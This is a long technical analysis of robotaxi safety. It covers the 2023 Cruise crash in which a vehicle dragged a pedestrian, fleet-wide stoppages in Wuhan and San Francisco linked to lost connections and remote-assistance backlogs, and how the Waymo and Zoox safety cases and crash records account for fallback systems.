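Within a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software was tracking her only intermittently. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because it detected occupied space ahead, but by then it could slow by only half a mile per hour before contact.

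Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the moment she landed in the lane. Nothing could have reacted instantly to the landing, but the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier. The robotaxi was then about 23 meters from where it would hit her. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 meters per second squared, it could have stopped in about 9 meters.

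This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Exponent's finding about human drivers is easier to accept. It assumes that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available.

### Why the software chose to pull over

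The collision detection subsystem in Cruise's software determined what the vehicle should do after a crash. According to Cruise's recall report, the vehicle would pull out of traffic after many types of collision and stay where it was after others, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The subsystem sorted objects into two groups, vulnerable road users and motor vehicles or other large objects. As a precaution, it treated unidentified objects as vulnerable road users. Exponent therefore concluded that the failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what the robotaxi did after the crash.

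The software had no similar safeguard for an uncertain location. To determine which side of the vehicle had been hit, the subsystem used the object's position just before impact. Lidar supplied much of that information, but the woman was lying so close to the front of the robotaxi that the vehicle blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, which was bent outward toward the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the robotaxi, so the subsystem recorded a side impact.

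A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered an "outermost lane stop", a milder response in which the vehicle moves to the lane nearest the curb. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not recognize this and drove on. Exponent calls the mistaken side-impact classification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Its account suggests that correcting either one would probably have kept the robotaxi stopped.

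Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a performance insufficiency, although the map contained a clear error. Backup computers, brakes and power supplies would have made no difference, because they would have carried out the same pull-over.

The poor tracking left the software with only an unidentified object to brake for, and then gave the collision detection subsystem the wrong position. This is a common-cause failure between the driving software and its fallback. A minimal-risk maneuver that depends on the same tracking can be affected by the same error that made it necessary. This is especially likely after a collision, when the person may be on the ground, moving in an unusual way and too close for the sensors to see.

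### What finally stopped the vehicle

The robotaxi had other evidence that something was wrong. Its left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after contact and set off the anti-lock brakes. During the pull-over, her body resisted the vehicle's movement and activated the traction control. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the vehicle came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

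The robotaxi stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Once the difference had built up enough, the vehicle entered one of five "degraded states" that Cruise had designed for malfunctions. These ranged from a harmless malfunction, after which the vehicle could finish its shift, to a total loss of the main driving system, after which it would stop quickly in its lane. The wheels and their sensors were working, though, and the mismatch came from the person trapped under the car.

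The wheel check worked when the collision detection subsystem failed because it did not depend on locating anyone. But it was slow. The vehicle entered the degraded state four seconds after it began to pull over, and took another three seconds to stop. Exponent describes an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise's definition of the state called for slowing gradually. Even from its top speed of 7.7 miles per hour during the pull-over, the robotaxi could have stopped in less than a second by braking at 4 meters per second squared.

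Without the mismatch, the dragging could have lasted much longer. Cruise chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly told colleagues the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, that the company's vehicles were programmed to travel up to 100 feet, or a whole block, while looking for a safe place to stop.

### Recall 23E-086

On October 3, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the vehicles detected people close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise kept its driverless vehicles on the road until late October.

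Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 vehicles that ran the driverless software with this subsystem. According to the report, the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the vehicle's path. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

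One such collision every 10 million to 100 million miles is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. At Cruise's rate, Waymo would have had about 3 to 27 in the 270 million miles it had driven without a human driver by mid-2026. Cruise had driven a little more than five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39 percent if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it is one per 100 million. One crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher end of the range better.

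Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and says that a vehicle with the new software would have stayed still in the same situation, but its filing doesn't explain what changed. The update might locate people better, or it might make the vehicle stay put more often when it is unsure. The second change would protect against more kinds of error but leave more vehicles stopped in traffic. Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service (Cruise, 2023), but driverless service never resumed.

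California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated October 24, says the pull-over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The DMV acted on the grounds that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that the company had not disclosed the maneuver at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

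NHTSA asked Cruise for incidents in which its system had failed to respond properly to a conflict, including during "fallback and maneuvers meant to minimize risk". The agency thus treated the maneuver itself as a possible source of danger. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation in January 2025, because the recall addressed the behavior after a collision and Cruise no longer had any vehicles on public roads. The agency had identified five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries.

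### Cruise's account and Koopman's

Cruise first defended the pull-over as a safety measure, saying in a statement quoted by CalMatters (2023) that the vehicle had tried to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues". In a longer passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Regulators Shut Down Cruise Autonomous Vehicles Operating in San Francisco After Accidents* (2023), Cruise said that California requires vehicles to achieve a minimal risk condition after a collision. But J3016 defines that condition as a stable stop, so the robotaxi, which had already stopped, could have met the definition by staying where it was.

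By January 2024, Cruise had accepted that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact and that the map error had contributed. It still maintained that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck" the woman, a stronger claim than Exponent's statement that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

Koopman thinks the problems began well before the pull-over. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when something unexpected happened. He argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or take other action to protect the pedestrian. He also argues that a vehicle that has just seen a person hit a few feet away should not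 behave as if she has gone when its tracking fails.

He objects mainly that the robotaxi moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for its remote assistance staff. He proposes that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly.

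The timeline supports his argument for a short wait. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the robotaxi was still pulling over. One later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and being able to "see and hear the bumps". If the vehicle had waited even ten seconds, someone who knew it had hit a person could have told it to stay stopped. Exponent similarly says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

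A short wait in a traffic lane adds little risk. In the arbitrary units used earlier to compare stopping places, standing in the lane added 1 unit of risk per minute and pulling onto the shoulder added 4, so a 30-second pause would add only 0.5. The figure of 4 assumed an ordinary pull-over, with nobody under the car. The pause would be riskier on a fast road, and a vehicle with no connection would need another way to find out whether it was safe to move.

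Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a crash after which the robotaxi did wait before pulling over. The robotaxi braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit a pedestrian who had emerged from behind a stopped vehicle. The pedestrian stood up and walked to the sidewalk. The robotaxi stayed where it was at first, then moved to the side of the road and remained there until police allowed it to leave. Waymo doesn't say how long the robotaxi waited or whether a person approved the move. This was a much easier case than the Cruise crash, because the pedestrian had walked away in plain view.

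## Lost connections, remote assistance and fleets that stop together

Koopman proposes that a robotaxi stay still after a crash until someone has checked the scene, which depends on that person answering quickly. In October 2023, when a single Cruise car needed help, staff connected within five seconds. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, many cars stopped at once and help came slowly.

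### What a remote assistant controls

A remote assistant might confirm that a traffic light is out or suggest a way around a blocked lane, but the car's software still does all the driving. J3016 uses a separate term, remote driving, for when a person steers or brakes from a distance.

Delay is one reason for this division. If an assistant needs 20 seconds to look at the camera images and answer, a robotaxi moving at 13 meters per second travels 260 meters before the answer arrives. The assistant can't help the robotaxi avoid a cyclist who swings out one second ahead, but can help when the robotaxi is slow or stationary and has time to wait.

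The car also has to detect when it needs help. Waymo's vehicles request a "confirmation check" to have a person confirm the software's choice. The network that predicted with 95 percent confidence that the cyclist would brake would probably not have triggered such a request.

If nobody answers a request for remote assistance, the car can keep waiting, follow its own plan or begin a minimal-risk maneuver. Waiting does little harm when the car is alone on a quiet street.

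### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan, one of Baidu's main robotaxi cities. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). TechNode (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with hazard lights flashing. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get passengers out, and finished in the early hours of April 1.

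One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped abruptly. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. About half an hour later, the car played an automated voice message attributing the stop to a "network issue".

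Some passengers reached help much faster than others. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) saw a message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

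The best available count is about 100 cars. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026), while the police bulletin said only that there were several. McDee (2026), in *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis*, mentions reports of as many as 200 without giving a source.

Police reported no injuries. TechNode reports multiple rear-end collisions, and Wang mentions videos of cars hit from behind, but neither gives a number. A driver on an elevated road may see a stopped car too late to avoid it. At 22 meters per second (about 50 miles per hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs about 73 meters to stop, which may be farther than the driver can see around a bend or past a truck.

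### What stopped the cars

The most specific explanation comes from 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the stoppage. It says, without giving a source, that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" and made them stop where they were.

The official statements are compatible with that account but don't confirm it. Police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause, which could equally mean a failed server, a bad software update or a fault in the cars. An officer at the scene came closest to supporting the account, saying that "signals were cut off simultaneously" for around 100 cars (Financial News, 2026), but did not specify which signals. Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown between the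 cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software, but he was not part of the investigation.

Baidu's management has said very little about the stoppage. In the May call recorded in Baidu's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Robin Li spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" without naming it. The robotaxi highlights in the August results from Baidu (2026) don't mention it either. An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on April 2 that the findings would be made public, but in September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

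A lost connection is therefore the most likely explanation, but the passengers' accounts suggest that the loss was not complete. At least one SOS call got through. Lu said that the car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so that car could still steer and drive. Perhaps the mobile network was working and the cars had lost contact with one essential service at Baidu. If so, a software rule may have stopped many of them while their sensors, brakes and steering worked normally.

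### The service since April

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on April 1. Wang and TechNode reported within days that it was resuming, but later coverage describes a shutdown of about four months. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new licenses for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, which affected Pony.ai as well. Authorizations were possible again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

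In early August, people could again order Apollo Go cars in three outer districts of Wuhan. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart that avoids the busy center. Passengers in one district completed trips normally, while people in another could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

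Three days later, Waymo published an explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

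Waymo's main remedy was to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures. During the outage, it paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The 7,000 crossings show that the software could often handle a dark signal. Waymo didn't publish how many cars sent requests for help, how long they waited or how many assistants were on duty, so outsiders can't tell how close the system came to keeping up with the requests.

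FintecDaily quotes people in the industry who compared the two events and said the Waymo cars had also stopped under a minimal-risk strategy, but Waymo's own account describes cars waiting for an answer. A waiting car has no fault and may still be inside its ODD, in which case neither of J3016's triggers for a fallback applies. Unless its designers set a time limit, it could wait in the lane and never start a maneuver to get out of the way.

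### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for a fleet

Suppose 20 assistants each handle one request a minute, and 100 cars ask for help at the same moment. The last cars get their answers after five minutes. The average wait is three minutes, so the cars spend a total of 300 minutes standing in traffic. If only 20 cars had asked, the total would have been 20 minutes, so five times as many requests cause 15 times as much obstruction.

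A long queue also changes the right decision for each car. The table uses the earlier risk figures for stopping in the lane (1 unit, plus 1 per minute) and on the shoulder (4 units, plus 0.1 per minute):

| Position in the queue | Wait for an answer | Risk in the lane | Risk on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 minute | 2 | 4.1 |
| 21–40 | 2 minutes | 3 | 4.2 |
| 41–60 | 3 minutes | 4 | 4.3 |
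| 61–80 | 4 minutes | 5 | 4.4 |
| 81–100 | 5 minutes | 6 | 4.5 |

Waiting in the lane is the right choice only for the first 60 cars in the queue, although all 100 may face the same scene. A car can't work out its place from its sensors. The risk per minute may also rise as more cars stop, because they block each other and any ambulance that needs the road.

A power cut lasts for hours, so new requests keep arriving. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for help at 5 percent of them. That makes 25 requests a minute, but 20 assistants who spend a minute on each request can handle only 20. After an hour, 300 cars will be waiting, and a new request will take about 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. If the cars ask for help at only 3 percent of signals, there are 15 requests a minute and the assistants keep up. But if congestion makes each scene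 harder to judge and a request takes 90 seconds, the assistants can handle only about 13 a minute and a backlog forms again.

The same arithmetic applies to crews sent out to the cars. Ten crews that each need ten minutes per car would take 100 minutes to clear 100 cars, nearly as long as the longest waits in Wuhan.

Both events are common-cause failures across a fleet. Each robotaxi has its own backup computer and brakes, but these don't help when every car depends on the same remote service or group of assistants. A second mobile connection would help if one phone network failed, but not if the server at the other end failed.

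Safety figures for individual cars can hide the effect of a whole fleet stopping at once. Suppose each of 500 robotaxis spends one hour in every 1,000 stopped in a lane because of its own faults. An average of 0.5 cars are then blocking a lane at any given time. If a server failure also stops the whole fleet for one hour a year, each car's stopped time rises by only about 11 percent, but all 500 cars are blocking lanes during that hour.

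### Keeping one failure from stopping every car

The most direct response is to let cars make more decisions without asking a person. China's new national standard requires this when remote help fails. Waymo's power-cut update has a similar effect, because alerting every car to an outage can replace thousands of separate requests for help with dark signals. But fewer people then check the software's decisions. During the San Francisco outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. A car that proceeds through a dark signal after receiving the alert must still detect the officer, and if it fails to, there may be no one watching to correct it.

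Developers can also spread out the requests. A car could ask for help while it is still approaching a dark signal, or the company could route cars around the affected area. Assistants could also answer the cars in the most dangerous places first. Suppose 20 of the 100 waiting cars are on fast roads, where each minute adds 5 units of risk, and the other 80 are on city streets, where each minute adds 1. Answering in random order adds about 540 units of risk. Answering the 20 cars on fast roads first adds 380, which is 30 percent less, and requires no extra staff.

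A car that gets no answer from remote assistance could wait for a set time, then look for a place to pull over. The wait has to be long enough that cars don't pull over at every gap in mobile coverage. Zhu said that the Wuhan cars should ideally have moved to the roadside. Pulling over suits a car that has lost only its connection, because it can still detect its surroundings and steer. A car that has been in a collision would need stricter rules, since the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during an automatic pull-over.

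Waymo could tell its fleet to park because its cars were still connected. If the Wuhan cars had lost their link to Baidu, a similar order might not have reached them, so each car must already carry instructions for a lost connection.

If 100 cars look for somewhere to park at once, they may choose the same few places. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. A remote assistant who sees one car at a time might tell it to proceed when the car in front is also waiting for an answer. A person or program has to see the whole group and decide which car moves first.

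## What the Waymo and Zoox safety cases rest on

Waymo and Zoox have each published an account of how they decide that a vehicle is safe enough to drive without a human. Both rely on backup hardware and planned fault responses to deal with broken parts. For driving errors, such as misjudging a cyclist beside a parked van, they rely mainly on simulations, tests and crash data for the complete driving system. Neither says how much of that system's performance comes from its fallback layers.

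### Waymo's top claim

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless service has an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) takes the term from industry standards. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards, so the claim allows for some crashes. The claim covers the whole service, including dispatching, roadside help and remote assistance.

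Waymo divides the possible sources of harm into three classes:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placement of the sensors.
- Behavioral hazards come from the way the vehicle drives, such as getting too close to other road users.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person gaining access to a vehicle.

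The classes overlap, since an electronic fault can also make the vehicle drive badly.

For each class, Waymo sets acceptance criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is low enough. The safety case then has to support the claims that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the service meets it. The case presents each argument in a table, with links to internal evidence, a statement of limitations and the reasons for rejecting alternatives. Waymo has published the template and an outline of one example, but not the completed case. Favarò and colleagues describe their work as "a methods paper, not a results paper".

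One example is Waymo's collision avoidance testing. In each simulated scenario, another road user does something dangerous, and Waymo compares its system's response with the response of a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road. To pass, the system must do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios.

This test covers a fully working system responding to somebody else's mistake, so it excludes conflicts the robotaxi starts and any driving after a fault. A good score would not show that the vehicle can avoid a cyclist while pulling over with a failed lidar. A human benchmark for that situation is also hard to find. Favarò and colleagues note that a blown tire allows a fair comparison with human drivers, but a failure of the driving system may have no human equivalent.

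### Twelve approval criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new combination of hardware and software:

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews | Class of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses and the resulting fixes | All three |
| Cybersecurity | Vulnerabilities and possible attacks | Architectural |
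| Verification and validation | Tests of each written requirement | All three |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous acts by others | Behavioral |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates against a human benchmark | Behavioral |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Behavioral |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Behavioral |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioral |
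| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause severe injuries | Behavioral |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible effect of each reported bug | Architectural and behavioral |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after fixes | All three |
| Field safety | New problems in the operating fleet | All three |

Waymo deals with hardware faults mainly through the system safety and verification criteria, which rest on the requirements and tests described earlier. If a requirement has not passed its test, engineers assess the risk and track any risk above "very low". In the safety case, backup computers, duplicate brakes and minimal-risk maneuvers count as ways of meeting these requirements.

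The case for safe driving behavior rests mainly on the predicted collision rate. In 2020, Waymo described two ways to estimate it. Engineers can run new software through recordings of earlier drives, or test it on public roads with a human driver on board and simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Both methods need a model of how other people would have reacted to the robotaxi, which adds uncertainty. Waymo now combines simulated collisions with real ones, sorts them by severity and compares the rates with those of human drivers.

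None of the twelve criteria measures a path checker or an independent collision-avoidance system separately. If one of these layers prevents a collision during a test, the result counts as a success for the whole driving system.

The impeded progress criterion comes closest to measuring the results of minimal-risk maneuvers. Waymo compares the predicted rates of improper stops and strandings (stops that end with someone retrieving the vehicle) with target rates, and separately considers stops near high-speed routes and delays for other vehicles. This criterion covers some of the harm that J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition leaves out, but low rates don't show that a vehicle with a fault stopped in the safest place it could reach.

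The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one number. According to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet produce a fully quantitative total for such different sources of harm. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a slower rollout, a limit on the fleet's mileage or a narrower ODD.

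The 2025 paper leaves out Waymo's targets, on the grounds that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore know what the board looks at, but not which results would make it refuse a release.

### Zoox's single estimate

In the framework that CleanTechnica reprints, Zoox combines the risks from driving, the robot platform and operations into overall estimates of how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per death. These estimates must meet the company's targets before it makes any safety-relevant change to the software, hardware or operating procedures. "We add all the risk up," Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president who had earlier contributed to Waymo's 2020 paper, told Axios.

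Miles per event can't simply be added together, so the calculation has to use rates. Suppose driving errors cause one injury every 2 million miles, platform faults one every 20 million and operational problems one every 50 million. The total, in injuries per million miles, is:

1/2 + 1/20 + 1/50 = 0.57

This is one injury every 1.75 million miles. Cutting injuries from platform faults by 90% would raise the distance only to 1.9 million miles, while halving injuries from driving errors would raise it to 3.1 million. Zoox hasn't published its real breakdown, so outsiders can't tell which improvement would prevent the most injuries. Zoox also needs a rule for injuries with more than one cause. If a weak lidar causes the driving software to miss a pedestrian, Zoox must count the injury under either the platform or driving, so that the sum doesn't include it twice.

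To estimate the risk from driving, Zoox's software searches simulated scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, then generates variations on them. Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such conditions. For example, if the robotaxi hits the cyclist in one of every 100 variations of the parked-van scene, and the fleet encounters a similar scene every 10,000 miles, the scene adds one collision per million miles to the estimate.

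Zoox also replays recorded drives, concentrating on rare and dangerous events. It stages some perception problems on a closed course because they are hard to reproduce accurately in simulation. It tests software on public roads in modified cars with human drivers before clearing it for driverless use.

Zoox counts its independent collision checker as part of driving performance. If the checker stops the robotaxi from hitting a cyclist in a test, the estimate of driving performance improves, but the estimate doesn't distinguish collisions the checker prevented from those the planner avoided.

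The platform estimate comes from fault analysis and tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. It includes the benefit of backup hardware and the steps that bring the vehicle to a safe state. The operations estimate allows for mistakes by remote staff and failures of their tools.

Zoox builds its human benchmark from federal data on crashes, deaths and mileage, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use. It aims to be "significantly safer" than that benchmark but has not published the margin.

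Hommes told Axios that Zoox chose an analytical approach because a vehicle without human controls can't build up supervised test miles as Waymo's cars did. She said about 3 million miles of real driving now give the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence is plausible for minor collisions, but not for the most serious ones. If Zoox's streets were as risky as those in Waymo's crash comparison, human drivers would average about 11 injury crashes in 3 million miles, but only about 0.6 crashes with a serious injury or death. A vehicle no safer than a human driver would then have a 53 percent chance of avoiding a serious crash over that distance. Zoox's estimate for deaths must therefore depend almost entirely on simulation and analysis.

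### The claims compared

The table lists the main claims of Waymo and Zoox. In the last column, "guarantee" means a proven limit on a learned module's errors.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Fallback layer credited | Guarantee about a learned module offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: the service poses no unreasonable risk | Twelve criteria, weighed by senior staff | None separately | None |
| Waymo: the vehicle responds safely to faults | Requirements, hardware tests and closed-course tests | Backup computer, brakes, steering and power, plus minimal-risk maneuvers | None |
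| Waymo: the vehicle avoids collisions that others start | Simulated scenarios, compared with a model of an attentive human | None separately | None, only scores for the whole driving system |
| Waymo: predicted crash rates compare acceptably with human rates | Road data and simulation | None separately | None, only a rate for the whole driving system |
| Waymo: improper stops and strandings are rare enough | Predicted rates, compared with targets | Minimal-risk maneuvers, indirectly | None |
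| Zoox: the robotaxi is significantly safer than a human driver | Combined estimate of miles per collision, injury and death | All layers, within the total | None |
| Zoox: the robotaxi drives safely | Simulation, replayed drives, closed-course tests and supervised road tests | Independent collision checker, within the driving estimate | None, only an estimate for all the driving software |
| Zoox: the platform handles faults safely | Fault analysis and fault-injection tests | Backup hardware, monitors and safe-state responses | None |
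| Zoox: remote support adds little risk | Hazard analysis and tests of staff | None, because the staff are not an onboard layer | None |

The safety cases explicitly credit fallback layers mainly in their claims about faults. Engineers can test a backup by disabling the part it replaces, but they have no equally simple way to make a prediction network misjudge a cyclist in every way it might on the road.

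The lack of guarantees doesn't invalidate either safety case. Vehicle-level tests can be more informative than a proven limit on one module's errors, because a small error may cause a crash in one scene while a large one may do no harm in another. But test results apply only to conditions like those tested. They also provide little evidence about the module itself, since a robotaxi might avoid a swerving cyclist because it predicted the swerve or because it always slows down near parked vans.

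### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has far more road data than Zoox. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
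| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes in the most serious category, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 86 percent less frequent. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

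A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, supports these results. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage.

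Together, these studies are strong evidence that the complete vehicle crashes less often than human drivers on the same streets. They can't show how many crashes a fallback layer prevented, because crash databases only record crashes that happened.

Suppose two companies drive the same distance, and each has 180 injury crashes. At the first company, the main software makes 200 errors that would injure someone, and a backup catches 20 of them. At the second, the main software makes 1,800 such errors, and the backup catches 1,620. If a bad update disables both backups, the first company will have 200 injury crashes over the same distance again, and the second will have 1,800.

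Fallback layers can also cause crashes, and the record doesn't separate these out either. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 in all, were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. That is 48 percent fewer than the benchmark, compared with a 96 percent reduction at intersections. Some of the 88 may have happened because a robotaxi braked or stopped unexpectedly, but the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other or which part of the software triggered the braking.

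Waymo also pools miles from many hardware and software releases, because dividing them would weaken the statistics. If a new release had a less effective backup, the miles from older releases could hide the change for some time. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, through its approval process rather than from the crash record alone. It uses the record afterwards to check whether that process is working.

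### How to measure a layer's contribution

A developer could count how often each layer intervenes. The count is hard to interpret on its own, because frequent braking by a collision-avoidance system could mean that the planner makes many mistakes or that the system has many false alarms. Engineers would also have to simulate what would have happened without each intervention. Waymo already runs similar simulations when a test driver takes over.

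Suppose a backup brakes 500 times in 10 million miles, and simulations show that 40 of those interventions prevented a collision, 5 caused one, and the rest made no difference. In the same period, the vehicle has 10 collisions that the backup should have prevented but didn't. The backup therefore prevented 40 of the 50 collisions it should have, or 80 percent, and its net effect was 35 fewer collisions. Judging the backup requires all of these figures.

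The second method is to run the same scenarios with the layer on and with it off. Doing this on public roads without a human driver would be dangerous, but engineers could use simulation or a closed course. They could also record what the layer would have done while a test driver supervises the car.

The simulation has to include realistic raw sensor data. If it gives both the planner and the backup a correct list of objects, it can't show whether the backup would detect a pedestrian that the planner's perception had missed. Zoox's closed-course perception tests could help test this, because they use real sensors.

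Switching off one layer at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a path checker and a collision-avoidance system would each stop 90 of 100 dangerous plans, and 85 of those are the same plans. Together they stop 95. Switching off either one lets only 5 more through, so each appears almost unnecessary, but switching off both lets 95 more through. Engineers would need to test the system with each layer alone, with both and with neither.

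Neither Waymo nor Zoox has published how often each of its fallback layers intervenes, or results with a layer switched off. Waymo could probably collect useful data quickly, since its fleet drives millions of miles a week.

### The critics and the companies' replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their writers look for evidence that the system is safe. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues accept that this could apply to Waymo. For this reason, their template requires writers to state limitations and counterarguments, and the team that writes the case is separate from the people who developed the test methods. However, the people who developed the methods review the text, and the final independent reviewer also works for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-made argument doesn't mean the driving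 system is good.

UL 4600, of which Philip Koopman was a principal author, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" safety case. The published papers make Waymo's method comprehensible, but outsiders would need the targets and the evidence to judge whether the argument is compelling or valid. The same is true of Zoox's framework, which Axios notes is not an independent certification.

Koopman's work on Cruise also shows why a low average crash rate may not be enough. He objected to particular behaviors, such as speeding up toward a pedestrian in the vehicle's lane and moving again immediately after a collision. A fleet could have either fault and still crash less often than human drivers. Waymo agrees that averages can hide poor performance in individual situations, so it also reviews individual events, though outsiders can't check those reviews.

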